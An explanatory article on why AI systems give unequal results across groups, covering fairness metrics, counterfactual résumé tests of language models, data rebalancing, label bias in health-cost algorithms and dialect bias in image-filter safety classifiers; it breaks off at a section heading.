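# Why AI systems produce unequal results for different groups, and which remedies work

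## What group disparity is and how it is measured

A group disparity is a difference between groups in an AI system's error rates or in the results the system gives them. The groups may differ by race, sex, age, income or some other trait. Disparities occur in systems that score or classify people, such as credit models and medical screening tools, and in language models that write about people or make decisions about them. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) describes a heart-disease screening model that identified 89.0% of the men who had already had a heart attack but only 75.4% of the women who had.

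Gaps between groups have to be measured before taking up the harder question of where they arise, because two people can examine the same system and correctly report gaps of very different sizes. The source matters because a gap caused by missing data needs a different repair than one caused by a badly placed cut-off.

### From past cases to a decision

A system that scores people is usually built from past cases. Each case pairs facts about a person, called features, with a label, the recorded answer that the model is trained to predict. For a lender, the features might be income, debts and payment history, and the label would be whether the person repaid. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels about as closely as they can.

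The label deserves some suspicion because it is only a record of the outcome. *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, uses credit data from the US Federal Reserve. In that data, a bad outcome means that the person fell at least 90 days behind on some account, or acquired a public record item or a new collection account. This is close to, but not the same as, failing to repay the loan.

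The model gives each new applicant a score, usually between 0 and 1, which the lender can read as an estimated chance of repayment. The lender then picks a threshold and approves everyone who scores above it. The right threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. In the textbook chapter's example, a lender loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. If p is the chance of repayment, a loan is profitable on average only when p is greater than 6 × (1 − p), so the threshold is 6/7, or about 86%. If a bad loan loses only as much as a good one earns, the threshold drops to one half.

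### One lender, several gaps

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 600 people would repay, and the system approves 540 of them and 80 of the 400 who would not. In group B, 400 people would repay, and the system approves 280 of them and 60 of the 600 who would not.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share who would repay) | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
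| Selection rate (share approved) | 620 of 1,000 = 62% | 340 of 1,000 = 34% | 28 points |
| True positive rate | 540 of 600 = 90% | 280 of 400 = 70% | 20 points |
| False positive rate | 80 of 400 = 20% | 60 of 600 = 10% | 10 points |
| Accuracy | 860 of 1,000 = 86% | 820 of 1,000 = 82% | 4 points |
| Share of approvals repaid | 540 of 620 = 87% | 280 of 340 = 82% | about 5 points |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives a "yes". A difference in selection rates is a gap in results, and anyone with a list of decisions can compute it without knowing who would have repaid. Measuring gaps in error also requires the true outcomes. The true positive rate is the share of people who get a "yes" among those for whom it is correct, and the false positive rate is the share among those for whom it is wrong. Accuracy is the share of all decisions, both approvals and refusals, that are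 correct. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group, here 82%.

A critic can therefore report a gap of 28 points and the lender a gap of 4 from the same decisions. Accuracy looks nearly even because group B contains more people who would not repay, and the system correctly refuses 540 of those 600. Those correct refusals don't help the 120 people in group B who would have repaid but got no loan, compared with 60 in group A.

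The selection rate can also mislead. Base rates differ in this example, so even a lender who predicted repayment perfectly would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) objects to equal selection rates as a test of fairness because a perfect predictor can fail it, and a lender who picks carefully in one group and carelessly in the other can pass. If the system in the example approved group B's repayers and non-repayers at the same rates as group A's, it would approve 480 people in group B (360 repayers and 120 non-repayers), and the 28-point gap would shrink to 14 points. Roughly half of the gap therefore reflects the difference in base rates, and the other half reflects the difference in errors.

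The disparity also looks different when expressed as a ratio. Group B's selection rate is 55% of group A's, far below the 80% benchmark cited in American legal debates about unequal impact.

Calibration is a property of the scores, before any threshold comes in. A calibrated score means what it says: of the people with a score of 0.6, about 60% turn out positive. Good calibration in every group can sit beside a large gap in errors. The credit model in *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) had nearly identical calibration across income brackets, yet it caught 72.84% of low-income defaulters and only 55.98% of high-income ones. (In that model "positive" means default, so a high true positive rate is bad news for the applicants it covers. This reversal is common in credit and crime prediction, and it causes a good deal of confusion.)

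Reporting performance separately for each group is called disaggregated evaluation. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) warn that choices in its design influence the results. The choice of measure matters all the more because calibration within each group and equal error rates are incompatible except in trivial cases, as Benger and Ligett note in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*. Whether anyone ought to close a given gap is a moral question that no measure can settle.

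### Testing language models with counterfactual pairs

These measures are hard to apply to a language model that reads résumés, because there is often no true outcome to check against. Nobody knows how an invented applicant would have done in the job. Researchers have instead borrowed a method from labour economics, where experimenters mail employers matched applications under different names. They give the model counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as the name on a résumé. If the model's answers differ systematically within these pairs, the signal caused the difference.

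Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, built 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles from about 6,000 real job postings. The two profiles in a pair have the same education, work history, age and gender, but one has a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The model receives each profile separately, with an instruction to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. The gap is the share of "yes" answers for White names minus the share for Black names.

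In most pairs, both candidates get the same answer, so the gap depends only on the pairs that split. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, only the White-named candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference is 510 pairs out of 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. To test whether such a difference could be due to chance, Gao and his co-authors used McNemar's test, which here gives (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443), or about 186, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though for two of these the evidence was weak.

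A difference in interview rates is a net figure, because decisions that change in opposite directions cancel out. A gap near zero can therefore hide many arbitrary decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports differences of up to 12 points. At 12 points, one identity receives about 12 more invitations than the other for every 100 résumés submitted under both, but the name may have changed the decision for more than 12 of those résumés. In the test by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 3.01 points, but its answer changed with the name in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total.

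The same gap in percentage points can also matter more when employers are more selective. In a field experiment with human employers in Boston and Chicago, the callback rate was only 3.2 percentage points higher for applicants with White-sounding names than for those with Black-sounding names. Because employers called back so few applicants, that gap amounted to 50% more callbacks.

Comparing two copies of a résumé with different names also doesn't show whether the model penalised one candidate or favoured the other. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) addresses this by adding a nameless copy of each résumé. One model rated a strong finance résumé higher with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. Another rated an underqualified applicant's résumé lower with any of those names than with no name.

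A test of this kind measures the effect of everything that differs within the pair, which can easily include more than the name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five language models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by roughly 1% to 3%. But the male versions also used words like "decisive" where the female versions used words like "empathetic". In a follow-up on 300 résumés with the wording held equal, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, and in one of four that played a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap, and the adjectives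 and job descriptions accounted for the rest.

The two hiring studies also had opposite results on gender. Most of the newer models that Gao's team tested favoured women for callbacks, while the salary estimates favoured men throughout. The studies used different models and résumés, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to infer a language model's overall gender gap from one kind of output.

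### Five places where a gap can arise

Group disparities have five competing explanations, each with its own remedy. First, a group may have too few training examples for the model to learn from. The remedy is data rebalancing, which means collecting, resampling or reweighting examples so that smaller groups count for more. Second, the examples may be plentiful but have label bias, meaning that the recorded answers are wrong more often, or wrong in a worse direction, for one group. Data debiasing corrects those labels and their sources. Third, training itself can create or widen a gap. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that when a type of model cannot represent one group's pattern, a disparity can persist even with abundant, balanced and noise-free data. Model debiasing therefore changes the training objective or the model's internals. Fourth, the wording of a request to a language model may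 let group membership sway the answer. Prompt neutrality means rewording the request or removing details to prevent this, which is difficult because of proxies, features such as a name, postcode or college that reveal group membership without stating it. Fifth, a gap may appear only when a threshold is applied to the model's scores. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 133 models and found that, for chest X-rays within one hospital, race groups differed in false positive rate at the shared threshold but not significantly in how well the scores ranked patients. The remedy is threshold calibration, which adjusts scores or thresholds after training.

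### Why a gap does not reveal its cause

You can't tell the source of a gap from its size. Suppose that every applicant to the lender has either a strong file or a weak one. In both groups, 85% of people with strong files repay and 17% of people with weak files do. The lender approves all the strong files, 620 in group A and 340 in group B, and refuses all the weak ones.

In this example, no data is missing or mislabelled, and two people with the same file always get the same decision. Yet the selection rates are 62% for group A and 34% for group B, and the true positive rates are 89% and 72%, very close to those in the table above. These gaps arise because repayers in group B more often have weak files. A lender with corrupted records for group B could have much the same rates.

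In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined several ways in which groups can differ, in their features, their base rates or the link between the two. The best possible predictor did not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of these cases, and more data would not change that.

Hardt and colleagues had already taken this point further with two imaginary worlds. In one, the most accurate score combines a person's financial record with a marker of group membership, such as the language spoken at home, which helps predict repayment only because it reveals the group. Most people would call that profiling. In the other world, repayment depends only on income, the score is income, and incomes differ between the groups. The paper gives numbers for which each combination of group,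 outcome and score is equally common in both worlds. Therefore, no test that uses only those three quantities, including every measure in the lending table, can distinguish profiling from scoring people by income.

Equal accuracy across groups does not prove that a model is fair either. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) revisits a case in which models predicted health care costs equally well for Black and White patients. Because the health system had long underserved Black patients, their costs understated their needs, and the models directed too little care to them. Comparing accuracy could not have revealed this problem, which came from the choice of cost as the label.

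*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) concludes that every measure and every remedy rests on some assumption about how the data came to be. In its medical examples, clinics in one place may scan patients at a later stage of disease than clinics elsewhere, poor access to care may make a disease more common in one racial group, or software that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports may do worse in some languages. Each of these can lead to a gap between groups in the final model's results, and each may need a different fix.

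Some methods do narrow down the possible causes of a gap. Pfohl and colleagues propose reweighting the whole population so that its mix of features matches one group's, then comparing performance again. In the story of the two files, the gap would vanish, which would point to the mix of applicants as the cause. On US census data, features explained much of the difference between racial groups when the model predicted income above $50,000, but generally not when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance. A model that fits everyone badly can still pass this check.

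Changing the system is more direct than reanalysing its output. When applicants' income was removed from the credit model in *Beyond Aggregate Calibration*, the gap in true positive rate fell from 16.86 points to 7.49, so a little over half of the gap came from income. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately damage the training data instead. They delete a chosen share of one group's examples, flip a chosen share of its positive labels, or remove the strongest proxies, and then test the model on unaltered data. Any change in the gap then has a known cause, though flaws in real data are seldom so simple.

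## The view that some groups have too little data

People who hold this view think many group disparities result mainly from a shortage of training examples from some groups. Their remedy, data rebalancing, is attractive because it need not make anyone worse off.

### Gender Shades

The best-known evidence comes from an audit of facial analysis software. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female. They suspected that the usual test sets were hiding errors. In IJB-A, a US government test set, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist graded each person's skin type. The products had these error rates:

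| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A customer who looked only at the overall error rates, which ran from 6% to 12%, would have had no hint of this.

Poor photographs could have produced the same pattern, since the African parliaments' pictures tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African photographs, which were good quality and included both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in these photographs and nobody else.

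The claim that missing data caused these errors is an inference. None of the companies disclosed its training data, and a skewed public test set does not prove that a private training set has the same skew. Skin colour alone also doesn't explain the results well, because Face++ did as well on darker men as on lighter men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin may be associated with facial shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the training data.

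Raji and Buolamwini, in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the audited products in August 2018 and found that the error rate for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points within seven months of the audit. The gap was therefore not a fixed property of the faces or the photographs. But a company can lower an error rate by adding data, changing the model or moving a threshold, and a retest of the finished product doesn't show which change lowered it.

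### Why training neglects a small group

A shortage of data does harm in two ways. First, it makes estimates less reliable. If half of the people with a certain kind of credit file repay their loans, an estimate of that share from 25 people will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for an estimate from 2,500 people.

The other problem is that the group makes up a small share of the training data. Training usually minimises the average error over all examples. Suppose group B supplies 5% of the examples and group A the other 95%, and some adjustment to the model would raise B's error rate by 20 percentage points and lower A's by 2. The adjustment would add 0.05 × 20 = 1 point to the average error and remove 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 points. Since the average would fall by 0.9 points, training would adjust the model this way. If the two groups had equal weight, the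 same adjustment would add 10 points and remove 1, so the model would not be adjusted this way.

These problems need somewhat different remedies. Doubling the data for everyone makes the estimates for group B steadier, but B still supplies only 5% of the examples, so giving up accuracy on B to gain accuracy on the larger group improves the overall average as much as before. This trade-off exists only when the model can't fit both groups at once, and a flexible enough model with enough data can.

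### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, worked out how much of a gap more data could close. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size, and letting the resulting models vote on each person. The error rate of a typical model then has three parts:

- Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available features.
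- Bias is the error that arises where the majority vote differs from the best possible prediction. The word has its statistical meaning here and implies no prejudice.
- Variance is the error that arises because a single model, trained on a single sample, strays from the majority vote.

For each group, error = noise + bias + variance, and the gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in the three parts. (For yes-or-no decisions the terms carry weights, because a model that strays from a wrong majority vote is right by accident.)

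In an invented example, group A has an error rate of 10%, made up of 7 percentage points of noise, 2 of bias and 1 of variance. Group B has an error rate of 20%, made up of 9, 3 and 8. Of the 10-point gap, 7 points come from variance, and more examples of group B could remove them. One point comes from bias, which a more flexible model could reduce. The remaining 2 points come from noise, which more data of the same kind will not reduce, so the only remedy is to add new features, such as a better measure of income.

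Chen and colleagues also proved that when noise differs between groups, a model can equalise their error rates only by using extra information or by adding bias or variance, which makes its predictions worse than the available features allow. They find this loss of accuracy hard to defend in medicine, so they argue that a developer should look at the data before constraining the model.

Noise and bias are hard to measure separately because nobody has the best possible predictor. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) makes the same point and warns that researchers often use "label bias" to mean noise that differs between groups. A large noise term may therefore indicate bad labels as well as missing features.

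Chen and colleagues use learning curves to estimate how much of the gap in error between groups more data would close. They train the model on larger and larger subsets of the data, record each group's error at every size n, and fit the curve αn^(−β) + δ to each group's errors. The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. The difference between the groups' values of δ is therefore the part of the gap that more data would not close.

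Chen and colleagues tested this on US census records, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, and this gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The improvement then leveled off. A model trained on 80% of the roughly 32,500 records still missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues estimated that with unlimited data, about 4 points of that 6-point gap would remain, and the gap in false positive rates, about 8 points, would hardly change.

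So a shortage of people in the data did not cause most of the remaining gap in this example. Part of the gap appeared among managers and executives, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suspect that the recorded features predict pay better for male managers than for female managers. If so, more detailed job categories would help more than additional records.

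A small group doesn't always get the worst predictions. In a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 70.8%. The clearest case for collecting more data was a model that predicted ratings from the text of book reviews. Its mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men, and the analysis suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender could close the gap completely.

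### How to rebalance the data

Before collecting new data, the developer plots a learning curve for each group. If error for the worst-served group is still falling steeply as examples are added, the developer gathers more examples from the same population, labels them in the same way, retrains the model and measures the gap again. Building a separate model for the small group is usually a mistake. When Chen and colleagues tried separate models in preliminary work, error rates rose in every group because each model could no longer learn from the other groups' data.

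Collecting more data can be slow or expensive, so developers often rebalance what they have. Suppose a training set holds 950 people from group A and 50 from group B. Oversampling repeats examples from group B until there are 950, so each person appears about 19 times. Undersampling keeps all 50 people from B and a random 50 from A, which discards 90% of the data. Developers can also leave the data set unchanged but draw equally from both groups for each batch, the small set of examples that a neural network processes at each step of training. Or they can multiply the error on each B example by 19. All four methods make group B count for more in training, but they add no new information about it.

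Reweighing, despite its name, does something different. It gives each example a weight that depends on both its group s and its label y:

w(s, y) = P(s) × P(y) ÷ P(s, y)

The top of the fraction is the share of examples that would have this group and label if group and label were unrelated. The bottom is the actual share. In the lending example from the previous section, half of the 2,000 applicants belong to group A and half of all applicants would repay, so A's repayers would make up 25% of applicants if group and repayment were unrelated. They actually make up 30%, so their weight is 0.25 ÷ 0.30 = 0.83. B's repayers make up only 20%, so their weight is 0.25 ÷ 0.20 = 1.25. The same calculation gives a weight of 1.25 for A's non-repayers and 0.83 for B's.

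After this step, group A's 600 repayers count as 500 and group B's 400 count as 500, so the base rates change from 60% and 40% to 50% for both groups. This is a good correction if the difference was an artefact, for example because the lender had failed to record many of group B's repayments. If the difference is real, a model trained on the reweighted data will tend to overestimate group B's chance of repaying and underestimate group A's.

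Reweighing also leaves each group's total weight unchanged. A group that supplies 5% of the data still has 5% of the total weight afterwards, so reweighing does not help a group whose only problem is its small size.

### Dialects and image-generator filters

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) audited the safety filters that screen requests to image generators, then varied the training data to see whether the gap between groups changed.

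Kim and colleagues began with 4,616 prompts in standard American English, of which 2,400 were harmless descriptions of everyday scenes. A language model rewrote each prompt in five other varieties of English. Each rewritten prompt describes the same picture as its original, so the two form a counterfactual pair in which dialect signals group membership. To check the rewriting, they had a different model translate the prompts back into standard English, and an automated judge found the same content in 98.5% of them.

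To check whether a filter might react badly to any unusual text, Kim and colleagues put random typing errors into the standard prompts. They added enough errors to make the misspelled prompt as far from the original as the dialect version was. They measured that distance with CLIP, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers.

One open-source filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English. Its results for the other varieties were:

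| Variety | False positive rate | Change due to dialect | Change due to matched typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | 43.8% | +28.2 points | −0.1 |
| African American Vernacular English | 32.4% | +16.8 | 0.0 |
| Colloquial Singaporean English | 21.3% | +5.7 | +0.4 |
| Indian English | 15.7% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | −7.5 | −0.1 |

Typos made almost no difference to the filter's scores, so it was reacting to something in the dialects themselves. It scored a description of a boy on a skateboard 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typos, and 0.92 in African American Vernacular English. Any score above 0.5 counts as unsafe.

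Other filters behaved differently on harmless prompts. LatentGuard's false positive rate rose by 4.3 points for African American Vernacular English, but matched typos also raised it by 3.1 points. For Chicano, Indian and Jamaican English, the typos raised the rate more than the dialect did. LatentGuard therefore seems to have trouble with unfamiliar text in general. OpenAI's moderation service flagged fewer than 0.3% of the harmless prompts in every variety.

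Kim and colleagues then trained filters of their own, with the same design as NSFW-T. They kept the size of the training set fixed and changed only the share of standard English, with ten training runs for each mix:

| Standard English in the training data | Worst-group accuracy | Average gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.2% | 11.5 points |
| 99.5% | 84.6% | 5.2 |
| 99.0% | 99.5% | 0.1 |
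| 97.5% | 99.1% | 0.2 |
| One sixth (all six varieties equal) | 99.95% | 0.0 |

The gap appeared only when dialect was almost absent from the training set. The set held roughly 4,150 prompts, so 1% of it is about 40 prompts, or eight per dialect. Kim and colleagues describe a fully balanced collection as practically infeasible for marginalised dialects, and their results suggest that it may also be unnecessary.

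When standard English made up 99.5% of the training data, group-balanced batches cut the gap from 5.2 points to 3.0. Adding worst-group training, which minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst, reduced it only slightly further, to 2.9. Balanced sampling therefore accounted for most of the reduction, but results varied so much from run to run (standard deviations of 5 to 7 points) that even its contribution is uncertain.

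This is good evidence that missing data can create a gap and that a little data can remove it. It is less clear whether a few dozen examples would be enough for a filter in real use. The harmless prompts came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a separate collection, which probably made them easy to tell apart, and accuracy was close to 100% in most conditions. Dialect written by a single language model is also likely to be more uniform than dialect written by people. A shortage of data also doesn't explain why NSFW-T treated Indian English like standard English and flagged Jamaican English less often, unless its training data covered those two varieties better.

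### Scoring the answers of English learners

Forty examples helped a lot in the dialect trial. In a study of school tests, adding twenty examples often helped little, and the effect depended a good deal on where they came from.

*BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines automated scoring of short science answers written by eighth-grade students in California. Human graders gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. Students who were still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers, but their top-scoring answers made up less than 1% of the total. A model that minimises average error therefore learns what a top answer looks like almost entirely from fluent writers. It may mark down an English learner who has the science right but phrases it differently.

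Wang and colleagues chose five test questions with about 200,000 answers each. They trained the model on 1% of the available training data, to imitate a smaller test, and kept a large set of answers to check the results. The human graders had given top scores to a larger share of fluent students than of learners. The model widened that difference on all five questions by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3% to 9% of the original difference. The effect was modest but statistically significant each time.

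The researchers then added 20 top-scoring learner answers to the training data, obtained in four different ways. Averaged over the five questions, the results come out as follows:

| Added answers | Average widening of the gap | Questions on which the widening shrank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 points | – |
| Copies of existing answers (oversampling) | 1.17 | 3 of 5 |
| Paraphrases of existing answers | 1.31 | 1 of 5 |
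| New answers from real students | 0.90 | 4 of 5 |
| Synthetic answers (BRIDGE) | 0.67 | 4 of 5 |

Oversampling made almost no difference on average, and on the fourth question it increased the widening from 1.56 to 2.00 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since a model trained on copies and light rewrites of a handful of answers learns to recognise little beyond those answers. Even 20 new answers from real students removed only about a quarter of the widening. All four methods increased the widening on the fourth question.

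BRIDGE, the researchers' own method, has a language model rewrite a fluent student's top-scoring answer in the style of a language learner, keeping the scientific content. A second model discards any results that don't look like real student writing. Wang and colleagues think these answers can work better than real ones because they give the scoring model the same content in different prose, which makes it clearer that the prose shouldn't affect the score. The method assumes that content and style can be separated, which is reasonable for a short science answer but much less so for an essay. The differences between methods were often no larger than the variation between training runs, so the ranking in the table is tentative.

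### When the balancing method changes the result

Retraining a whole model on balanced data can be expensive, and developers often don't know which group each person belongs to. Last-layer retraining reduces both problems. A neural network turns its input into learned features, and its last layer combines them into a decision. The developer keeps the features, discards the last layer and trains a new one on a smaller set of examples that the network has not seen.

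Earlier researchers had found that retraining a model's last layer on a smaller set of data raised worst-group accuracy, even when that set seemed to be as unbalanced as the original data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples in both stages from 1:20 to 1:1. Retraining brought a significant gain only when the new set was better balanced than the original, so the gain came from the better balance. The method is still useful because a developer needs to know group membership only for the smaller set.

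How a developer balanced the data mattered a great deal. Oversampling a group and giving its examples more weight are mathematically equivalent on average, and both led to a steep fall in worst-group accuracy as training continued. This happened on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with few blond men, in which the model has to recognise blond hair, and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Undersampling avoided the fall on both datasets.

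Undersampling can do harm, however, depending on which groups it equalises. Hill and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. They found that it did harm when they equalised the numbers of the two kinds of bird and ignored the backgrounds, which threw away examples from groups that were already tiny. It worked well when they equalised all four combinations of bird and background.

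Equal group sizes are not always best, either. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence contradicts the other, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached the same size. Average accuracy varied far less in these experiments, so a developer who tracks only the average could miss a collapse in worst-group accuracy.

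## The view that the data record unequal treatment

A model learns the answers in its training records, whether or not they are correct. People who hold this view think many group disparities arise because those answers are less accurate for some groups, often as a result of how lenders, doctors or police treated those groups in the past. Their remedy is data debiasing, which corrects the answers or their sources.

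Suppose 100 past applicants from group B had the same kind of credit file, and 60 of them repaid. The lender's records wrongly list one in five of those repayments as a default, so they show only 48 repayments. A model that fits these records gives everyone with such a file a score of 0.48. If the threshold is 0.5, the lender refuses them all, although 60% would repay.

More records of this kind would make the estimate of 48% more precise without moving it any closer to 60%. Checking the model against the lender's own records wouldn't reveal the problem, because 48% of the people with a score of 0.48 have a recorded repayment, which makes the model look calibrated.

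The damage also depends on whether the applications contain a proxy for group membership. Suppose 100 applicants from group A had the same kind of file, 60 of them repaid, and their records are correct. If nothing in the applications distinguishes the groups, the model gives all 200 people a score of (60 + 48) ÷ 200 = 0.54, and the lender approves everyone. If a postcode separates the groups, the model fits the records better by giving group A 0.60 and group B 0.48, and the lender refuses only group B.

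### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

American health systems use commercial algorithms to pick patients for care-management programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that one widely used algorithm gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors were asked to consider enrolling other patients above the 55th percentile.

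The algorithm did not use race as an input. Yet at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. This gap arose from the label the developer had trained the algorithm to predict, which was each patient's medical costs in the following year. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so they were on average sicker than White patients with the same predicted costs.

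*Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives socioeconomic status and access to insurance a central role in racial spending gaps. Everyone in the hospital study had insurance, so other barriers must have mattered there. Obermeyer and his co-authors suggest that these included transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

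To estimate the size of the problem, they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No algorithm could achieve quite this result, because the swaps relied on how ill patients turned out to be. A second experiment gives a better idea of what a different label can do. The researchers trained three models in the same way on the same inputs and changed only the label:

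| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among the patients the model flagged. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, so which to predict depends partly on whether the programme exists to save money or to treat the sickest people.

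Human review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random within each band of scores.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company then tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Because only the label changed, this is strong evidence about the cause of the disparity. The test measured who gets a high score, however, and doesn't show whether anyone's health improved.

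If the label is wrong, a more accurate model can make matters worse. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* describes Franklin, a model that predicts costs in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, much better than the HCC model it was compared with. HCC placed 10.1% of Black and 12.2% of Hispanic beneficiaries in the tenth of people with the lowest predicted costs. Franklin placed 15.8% and 22.9% there, close to the shares in the lowest tenth by actual spending. Models like these help set payments to insurance plans and don't choose patients for care. But if low spending partly reflects poor access to care, Franklin's predictions reproduce that effect more closely than HCC's do.

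*Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* tests a change to the payment formula that makes payments for minority groups match "fair spending targets" instead of past spending, while keeping total spending about the same. This method still requires someone to decide what fair spending would have been.

A developer can often compare several labels before building anything large. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients (3% of the total) from the hospital data to test total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels. The sample was large enough to show which label led to the least racial bias.

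### Diseases that nobody recorded

A patient gets a diagnosis only after a doctor orders a test and records the result, so diagnoses can miss disease, even though they seem better labels than bills. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, measured how much disease this process misses. They used UK Biobank, a research project that took blood from every participant at enrolment, whether or not a doctor saw a need. Among the 186,449 participants they studied, 19% of those with blood sugar in the diabetic range had no record of diabetes. The figure was 32% for poor kidney function and 62% for anaemia.

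Jeong and colleagues then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis should have a test. They trained some on recorded diagnoses and others on the enrolment blood tests, using the same inputs for both. Among the 10% of people each model scored highest, the models trained on diagnoses found 26% fewer cases of diabetes, 23% fewer of poor kidney function and 29% fewer of anaemia than those trained on blood tests.

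For diabetes, the whole difference came from non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of their unrecorded cases, and the one trained on blood tests found 89%. The second model found more because it selected 74% of non-white participants with no recorded diagnosis for testing, compared with 26% for the first. Only about 3% of those selected by either model had a result in the diabetic range. The blood test may also be biased, because it measures sugar attached to haemoglobin, which can be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar. The new label is better, but some of the apparent gain may be false.

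Label bias can disadvantage a group one would not expect. Among people with anaemia, 57% of non-white participants already had a record of it, compared with 36% of white participants. More deprived participants were also more likely to have a record. Severity did not explain these differences, and the study could not establish what did.

Later diagnoses are a poor check on such a model. The model that best predicted who would be diagnosed with anaemia within five years was the worst of four at identifying who had it at enrolment, so a developer who compared the models on medical records alone would have picked the wrong one.

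### Relabelling a sample

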